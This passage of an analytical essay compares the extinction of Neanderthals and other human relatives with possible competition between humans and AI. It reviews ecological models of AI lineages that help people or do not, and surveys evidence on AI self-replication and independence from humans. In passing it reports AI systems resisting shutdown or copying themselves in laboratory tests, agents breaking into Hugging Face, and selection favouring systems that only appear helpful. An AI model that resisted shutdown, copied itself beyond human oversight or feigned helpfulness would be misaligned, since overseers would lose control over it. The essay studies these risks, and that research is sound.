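Another possibility is that Neanderthals died out because there were too few of them. Their DNA varies little, which suggests a breeding population of only a few thousand. In simulations published in 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues found that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and bad luck could have eliminated them within 10,000 years, even without a competitor. Badali and Zilman's formula estimates how long chance alone would take to eliminate one of two evenly matched populations that share a region and have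 identical niches. Assuming 25-year generations, it would take about 86,000 years in a region that supports 5,000 people, and about 3,450 years in one that supports 200. Chance alone could therefore have eliminated Neanderthals quickly from isolated valleys, but probably not from a whole continent.

Interbreeding makes "extinction" a less exact description of what happened to these relatives. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some peoples of Oceania get several per cent from Denisovans. A small group that mixes with a much larger one can vanish as a separate population even if many of its members have descendants. Some Neanderthals evidently have living descendants, though 2% is too little to suggest that Neanderthals and modern humans merged on equal terms.

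These causes could easily have worked together. If *H. sapiens* took the best hunting grounds, Neanderthals would have been left in smaller groups. A harsh winter could then have killed some of those groups, and survivors might have joined the newcomers. The evidence is not enough to determine how large a part competition played, but *H. sapiens* and Neanderthals coexisted in Europe for far less time than *H. erectus* and *P. boisei* did in Kenya.

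Van Holstein and Foley raise another possibility, which resembles Mayr's argument about empty niches. Climate may have killed most of the last human relatives, as it had probably killed earlier ones. New species had replaced the earlier ones, but this time *H. sapiens* already lived in so many ways and places that no new species could form.

### The generalist specialist

In 2018 the archaeologists Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart proposed that *H. sapiens* had a different niche from its relatives. *Homo Sapiens Developed a New Ecological Niche*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, explains that ecologists usually contrast generalists, which can live in many conditions, with specialists, which depend on a few. Roberts and Stewart call *H. sapiens* a "generalist specialist", a species that lives almost everywhere but includes populations specialised for particular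 places, such as mammoth hunters in the far north and foragers in mountain rainforests.

A review of the environments that other species of *Homo* used found mostly mixtures of forest and grassland, even for Neanderthals, which some researchers had considered cold specialists. By at least 45,000 years ago, *H. sapiens* was spreading quickly through tropical rainforest and the far north. Stewart suggests that food sharing, exchange and rituals among unrelated people helped groups cope with local changes and outcompete other species.

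If this account is right, the last human relatives died out at least partly because one species acquired a much wider niche that included theirs, not because all intelligent species have the same niche. By Hutchinson's rule, Neanderthals might have survived within that wider niche if they had hunted better than *H. sapiens* in just one cold valley. But a competitor that could develop a local way of life in every valley would eventually have taken that one too, so having a different, smaller niche would not have protected them.

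Roberts and Stewart said that evidence of other *Homo* species in extreme environments could disprove their proposal, and some has since appeared. In 2019 researchers described a Denisovan jaw, at least 160,000 years old, from a cave about 3,300 metres up on the Tibetan Plateau. In 2025 Julio Mercader and colleagues reported that *H. erectus* had lived in semi-desert in Tanzania about a million years ago. These finds weaken the claim that only *H. sapiens* could live in such places, though *H. sapiens* may still have been the only species to specialise in so many of them at once.

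### Why no other lineage developed technology

No other branch of life has produced an industrial civilisation either. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter suggested that the evolution of intelligent observers required at least one "hard step", a change so improbable that it would usually take longer than the Sun's lifetime. If he was right, Earth has only one technological species because even one was unlikely to evolve, not because of competition for a niche.

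*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives other reasons why something might appear to have evolved only once. Other lineages that evolved it may have died out without leaving recognisable traces. The first lineage may have filled the available niches and kept later ones from getting started (a priority effect). Or it may have destroyed the conditions that made its own origin possible. Photosynthetic life did this when it added oxygen to the air, because life had begun in an atmosphere with almost none.

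Mills and colleagues briefly suggest that intelligence like ours might have evolved several times among human relatives or other primates, and that humans might then have dominated the niche and driven the rest to extinction. They note that researchers still debate whether *H. sapiens* drove out the Neanderthals. Their suggestion rests on the same disputed extinctions, so it is not separate evidence for a single niche.

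Booth and Doolittle criticized this kind of reasoning about eukaryotic cells, the complex cells that make up animals and plants. All living eukaryotes descend from one ancestral population, and some biologists have suggested that its descendants outcompeted similar cells. Booth and Doolittle called that idea "ecologically naive". The same objection applies to human relatives, since one lineage outliving another does not show that it caused the other's extinction.

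One of the paper's examples suggests that a way of life can have room for exactly two lineages. Bacteria evolved at least two ways of living on light, one based on a molecule called retinal and the other on chlorophyll. One gets more energy from a given amount of light, and the other gets more from a given amount of protein. This trade-off prevents either from taking over completely, but each may keep new lineages like itself from arising. Brains and computer chips might divide intelligent work in a similar way if each had a lasting advantage that the other couldn't copy. However, the bacteria face a physical trade-off, while engineers can keep redesigning chips to improve their weak points.

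It is also too early to tell whether humans prevent other technological species from evolving. People have farmed for only about 12,000 years, which is very little time for another species to evolve human-level intelligence, even without competition. And even if humans have blocked that path for chimpanzees and crows, this would not stop AI, which people are deliberately making more capable.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

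The clearest lesson from the fossils is that tool-using species do not always exclude one another quickly. *H. erectus* seems to have lived near *H. habilis* for at least 160,000 years, although both probably used tools and could have learned to eat some of the same foods. An argument that AI will displace people therefore needs evidence about AI and cannot rest on a general rule about tool-using species.

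But these lineages changed very slowly. Human relatives made similar stone hand axes for more than a million years. In the worked example with an overlap of 0.1, coexistence ended after about 3.3 years because AI's advantage doubled every year. If the advantage had doubled every 100,000 years instead, the two populations could have coexisted for about 330,000 years. So long coexistence in the past is compatible with rapid exclusion today. *H. sapiens* had the fastest-changing culture of these lineages, and all the others disappeared while it was spreading.

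The fossil cases are too pessimistic in another respect. All human relatives needed food, water and places to live, and some hunted the same animals. A machine doesn't eat, so its needs could overlap with people's much less than those of Neanderthals overlapped with those of *H. sapiens*. Fossils can't show how much that would help, because every rival in the record had the same basic kind of body. Also, no human relative built its own competitor or supplied it with energy, as people now do for AI.

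## Whether humans and AI would compete or depend on each other

Competitive exclusion applies to populations that only reduce each other's growth, but people currently build, power and copy AI systems because they find many of them useful. Ecologists call an interaction mutualism when each population increases the other's growth. Even if AI is better described as part of human society than as a separate population, the models below can be applied with little more than the fact that some AI systems spread while others disappear.

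### How mutualism lasts and how it ends

Soybean plants house bacteria in small lumps on their roots, called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugar. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues found one reason why bacteria that take the sugar but supply no nitrogen don't take over, even though they could put more into their own reproduction. The researchers replaced the nitrogen around some nodules with argon, so the bacteria inside could supply almost nothing. The plants let less oxygen into those nodules, and the bacteria there multiplied less.

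The bacteria stayed helpful partly because the plants treated helpful bacteria better than unhelpful ones. The plants' need for nitrogen would not have been enough on its own. The arrangement also weakens when one side can manage alone. In soil that already contains plenty of nitrogen, a soybean plant grows fewer nodules for the bacteria to live in.

One population can also depend on another while harming it, as a tick does with a deer. In the competition equations, the deer's effect on the tick would have a negative *α* because the deer helps the tick grow, while the tick's effect on the deer would have a positive one. People could be in the deer's position if they kept supplying AI systems that took land and energy from them.

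The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly, because machines would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. But people depend on chickens and keep billions of them in crowded sheds, so dependence does not guarantee kind treatment.

### How helping people could benefit an AI lineage

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to work out when Butler would be right. Their unit is an AI "instance", a fixed amount of computing power large enough to run one copy of a standard model. Instances with the same inherited behaviour, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and release, which lasts three months to a year.

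In each generation, an AI instance either serves people or puts all its resources into making more copies of itself. Serving people, such as by supporting public health or maintaining infrastructure, uses a fraction *c* of its resources. Lineages differ in how often their instances serve people, and the ones that grow fastest become the most common. This doesn't require the systems to plan or care about anything, any more than it does for bacteria.

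A healthier or richer human population can support more AI, but this does not by itself favour the AI lineages that help people. If one lineage keeps power-station workers healthy, its rivals get the electricity too, without spending resources on helping. Helping gives a lineage an advantage only if people treat it better than they treat its rivals.

In the model, this treatment matters most after a disaster. Instances of one lineage share software, data centres and trained weights, so one fault, power failure or shutdown can stop them all. A disaster like this happens in each generation with probability *p*. People then restore each helpful instance with probability *s* and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is 0.5, they ignore past behaviour, and if it is 1, they restore every helpful instance and no others.

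In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, shocks hit 1 generation in 20 on average, helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, people choose perfectly, and AI cannot restore itself. In a normal generation, each unhelpful instance leaves 2 copies and each helpful one leaves 1.8. The last column of the table shows how many descendants each original instance would have after 19 normal generations and one shock.

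| Share of instances that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a shock | Copies after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| 10% | × 1.98 | × 0.1 | About 43,000 |
| 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | About 99,000 |
| 100% | × 1.8 | × 1 | About 71,000 |

Helping slows a lineage's growth a little in most years but keeps it from dying out in a bad one. The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock, then disappears. The one that always helps is safest, but it gives up more growth than it needs to. An even mix of helping and not helping works best here.

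People can also reward helpful systems in normal generations, for example with money or hardware. If the extra reward makes up for what systems lose by helping, selection favours lineages that always help. Paying customers already do something like this, at least when they can tell which systems are useful. The thresholds below don't account for such rewards, so they may give too pessimistic a picture of the present.

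### The two thresholds

Let *q* be AI's ability to restore itself after a shock, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The share of helpful instances that selection favours is then

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *q*) / (2*s* − 1)

Selection favours no help if the result is negative and constant help if it is above 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second term reduces that value because a lineage can get some of the same protection without helping, either from people who restore the wrong instances or from its own repairs.

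Setting the formula to zero gives two thresholds. For selection to favour any help, people's accuracy must be above

*s*ₘᵢₙ = [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *q*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

and AI's ability to restore itself must be below

*q*ₘₐₓ = (2*s* − 1)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*)

Lo and Zhao write *q* as the ratio of AI's restoration capacity to people's, *h*A/*h*H. Suppose a shock hits 1 generation in 50 and helping costs 10%, so *p* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.10. If AI cannot restore itself at all, *s*ₘᵢₙ is 0.118/0.138, or about 0.855. People must then restore more than 85.5% of helpful instances and fewer than 14.5% of unhelpful ones. Even if people choose perfectly, *q*ₘₐₓ is 0.02/0.098, or about 0.20, so selection no longer favours help once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

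The table gives the favoured share of helpful instances for several combinations.

| People's accuracy *s* | AI cannot restore itself | AI restores itself 10% as well as people do | 20% as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Growth in the AI population can itself raise *q* past the limit. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, a larger population leaves less help for each one, so *q* rises without any new technology. A lineage might also use resources to repair itself instead of serving people. Selection then favours whichever use restores more per unit of resources, so helpful behaviour can end abruptly when self-repair becomes slightly more efficient than human help.

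Human accuracy can decline too. Someone has to check which systems have been helpful, and people who don't check get the same benefits. In the model, careful choosing dies out if everyone shares the benefits equally, but it can survive if the people who check gain something extra and there are enough of them to begin with. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait, so this result is hard to apply to real institutions. A government can pay inspectors out of taxes, so checking can continue without being inherited.

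### Whether the help is enough for people to survive

Selection might favour some helpful behaviour but too little to keep people alive. In the model, the human population grows at a rate of its own, helpful AI activity raises that rate and unhelpful activity lowers it. Both effects become stronger as the number of AI instances per person rises. If they can grow without limit, the share of helpful instances that people need is

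harm / (harm + benefit)

where each is the effect of a given amount of activity on human growth. If helpful activity does twice as much good as unhelpful activity does harm, people need a third of instances to be helpful. In the worked case, selection favours at most 20%, and only 10% once AI restores itself a tenth as well as people do. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population in the model eventually falls to zero, even though some instances are still helping.

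AI that cannot restore itself does not have this effect. When there are fewer people, they restore fewer AI instances after each shock, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm, and people can recover. A deadly parasite can decline for a similar reason when it runs out of hosts. The result requires that there be an upper limit on how much AI can affect human growth, and that people's ability to restore AI approach zero as their numbers do.

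This protection does not guarantee a minimum human population. In the model, human numbers cannot decline permanently to zero, but they can fall very low before recovering, and a real population might not survive that. AI might also need only a small part of humanity. If 100,000 technicians could keep the machines running, AI's dependence on them would do little to protect everyone else.

Chance can decide the outcome when AI can restore itself but still responds to human help. More people can restore more instances, which makes helping more valuable to a lineage, and more help allows more people to live. The same process can run in reverse. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that differed only in when shocks occurred. In 52% of them, helpful behaviour rose above the required level within ten human generations. In one successful history, five shocks held AI back during the first human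 generation, which gave the human population time to grow. In a failed one, only one shock occurred, and AI became too numerous too soon.

### The assumptions behind these results

The insurance argument assumes that instances of one lineage behave independently, so that some can help while others don't. Copies of one model often respond alike, though different users give them different tasks. If all the instances of a lineage do the same thing in each generation, selection favours either always helping or never helping. Lo and Zhao's formula for this case makes the requirements in the worked example much stricter. Accuracy must be above about 0.994 instead of 0.855, and AI's ability to restore itself must be below 0.6% of people's ability to restore it, instead of below 20%.

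Lo and Zhao also assume shocks severe enough to wipe out every instance that nobody restores, but they have no record of such events from which to estimate *p*. They used no real-world data for the rest of the model either. They drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered plausible, with AI unable to restore itself, and found enough help for people's survival in 2.4% of them. This rose to 99.7% when they made four of the ranges more favourable at once. It was 36.4% with the original ranges and a reward in normal times worth 20% of an instance's earnings. They stress that these figures are not probabilities, and the spread shows how little anyone can conclude without measurements.

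Another difficulty is that selection can be slow. Most of the results describe the behaviour that selection eventually favours, but in three simulated cases a population took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to it. That is 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years. Developers and customers can change AI behaviour much faster, for better or worse. More capable systems might also plan, and behave well only while they needed people.

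People can refuse to copy systems that behave badly instead of waiting for shocks. Lo and Zhao find that this control can establish helpful behaviour. But if people's checks are unreliable, very harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful. Good behaviour also fades after the control ends unless people keep rewarding it.

Lo and Zhao's most important assumption for the question of exclusion is that unhelpful AI harms people. They do not derive this from competition for land, energy or anything else. Their model therefore describes how AI's dependence on people could restrain a harmful competitor, but it gives no evidence that AI would be one.

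### Other ecological models

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) assumes that humans and AI benefit each other, without asking how this could arise. People supply AI with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AI supplies people with prediction, coordination and physical help. The equations track resources, trust, social acceptance and how far AI has developed. Chakraborty assumes that society always changes in whatever direction most improves an overall score, which rises with safety, usefulness, reversibility and AI development and falls with conflict.

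Chakraborty proves that society will settle into a single stable state if governance, limits on growth, penalties for conflict and other restraints are stronger than the mutual benefits. Without enough restraint, two populations that reinforce each other could end up in any of several states, some of them bad for people. However, Chakraborty defines a "coexistence equilibrium" as any point where change stops, so the proof doesn't show that people would do well in the stable state.

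In Chakraborty's simplified computer model, 52.5% of 1,225 combinations of starting conditions led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit for either side. AI dominated more often when it began at a high level of development. Removing governance also led to domination, while too much governance prevented domination but left AI undeveloped and people with few benefits. The model uses no real-world data, and the percentages depend on which starting conditions were included.

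In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) aim to find indicators that could help governments assess risks from AI. They assume that models of populations and ecosystems can usefully represent AI, and derive three indicators from such models to illustrate the method. The indicators come from ecological theory rather than from observations of AI, so their value as warnings depends on how well the theory fits AI.

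### How far AI depends on people now

The second threshold in Lo and Zhao's model depends on how well AI can restore itself. Researchers have begun to test one part of this, a system's ability to copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as setting up a complete working replica, including the model and the software it needs, on other machines without human supervision.

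The results so far are mixed. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, separately measured the skills an AI needs to copy itself. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports complete copying in a test.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies from 2025 and found weak evidence in one that AI systems could replicate on their own and weak evidence in the other that they could not. Neither study showed a system continuing to replicate without human help under realistic conditions, where it would have to obtain resources and avoid removal.

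The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, likewise concluded that AI could not yet operate alone for long enough to escape human control, and that researchers had seen systems resist shutdown or copy themselves only in certain laboratory settings. It also noted that AI systems were rapidly improving at longer tasks. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July started on computers that people had built and were paying to run.

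Making one copy is also much easier than maintaining a population. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a lineage could persist in this way only if new copies appeared faster than people removed them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that agents that work together may have a critical population size. Below that size the population shrinks, and above it the population grows rapidly, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. The paper therefore recommends that developers increase the number of agents gradually and test how their combined abilities change.

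Hardware is another limit. *The Next Ecology*, a blog post, estimates that the computers needed to run a leading model cost about a million dollars. A program can copy itself onto existing computers, but doing so adds no chips to the world's supply. Self-copying could protect a lineage against a software fault or the loss of one data centre, but it would not help for long if people stopped repairing the power grid or replacing worn-out chips.

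Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes watching for the point at which an AI population could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She calls such a population self-sufficient and thinks it is plausible within 5 to 10 years. It would have to mine materials, make chips, generate power and repair its own machines, which today's systems cannot do.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this may never happen. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra disagree about the progress of robots, the importance of unwritten practical knowledge, and how strongly profit will push companies to automate. Success at copying software doesn't settle these points. A company could automate most of its factories long before it could do without the last few workers, so AI's need for people may shrink well before it disappears.

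### If the dependence ends

Even if an AI population no longer needed people, it would exclude them only if both needed the same scarce resource and AI had a large enough advantage. But a decline in the number of people would no longer stop AI's growth.

Suppose that while AI depends on people, its population can reach no larger a fraction of its full size than the human population does. If AI at full size would take up 80% of the room available to people, both populations settle at 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56%, of their full sizes. If AI then becomes independent and people do nothing to hold it back, it grows to its full size and leaves people at 20% of theirs.

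| Share of people's room that AI takes at full size | Humans while AI depends on them | Humans after AI becomes independent |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71% | 60% |
| 80% | 56% | 20% |
| 125% | 44% | 0 |

The numbers are only illustrative. In the last row, the two populations coexist before AI becomes independent but not afterward, even though their niches have not changed and each machine takes no more from people than before. A long period of peaceful coexistence with dependent AI would therefore be poor evidence about what would happen once it became independent.

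People might have become dependent on AI by the time it can operate without them. Lo and Zhao consider a population in which some people keep the ability to manage without AI. These people have fewer children in normal times but survive if AI fails. The share of such people that selection favours is the chance of a failure in each human generation divided by the proportional reduction in their number of children. If the chance is 3% and the reduction is 30%, only one person in ten keeps the ability. Firms and governments could lose such skills much faster if they stop training people in work that machines do more cheaply, as in the gradual displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

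Timing also matters. If people learn to reward helpful systems accurately while AI still depends on people, helpful lineages can be common when that dependence ends. If people learn this only afterwards, those lineages may already be rare and would have to recover from low numbers. Rewards for helpfulness would work only while people still had something that AI could not easily get without them.
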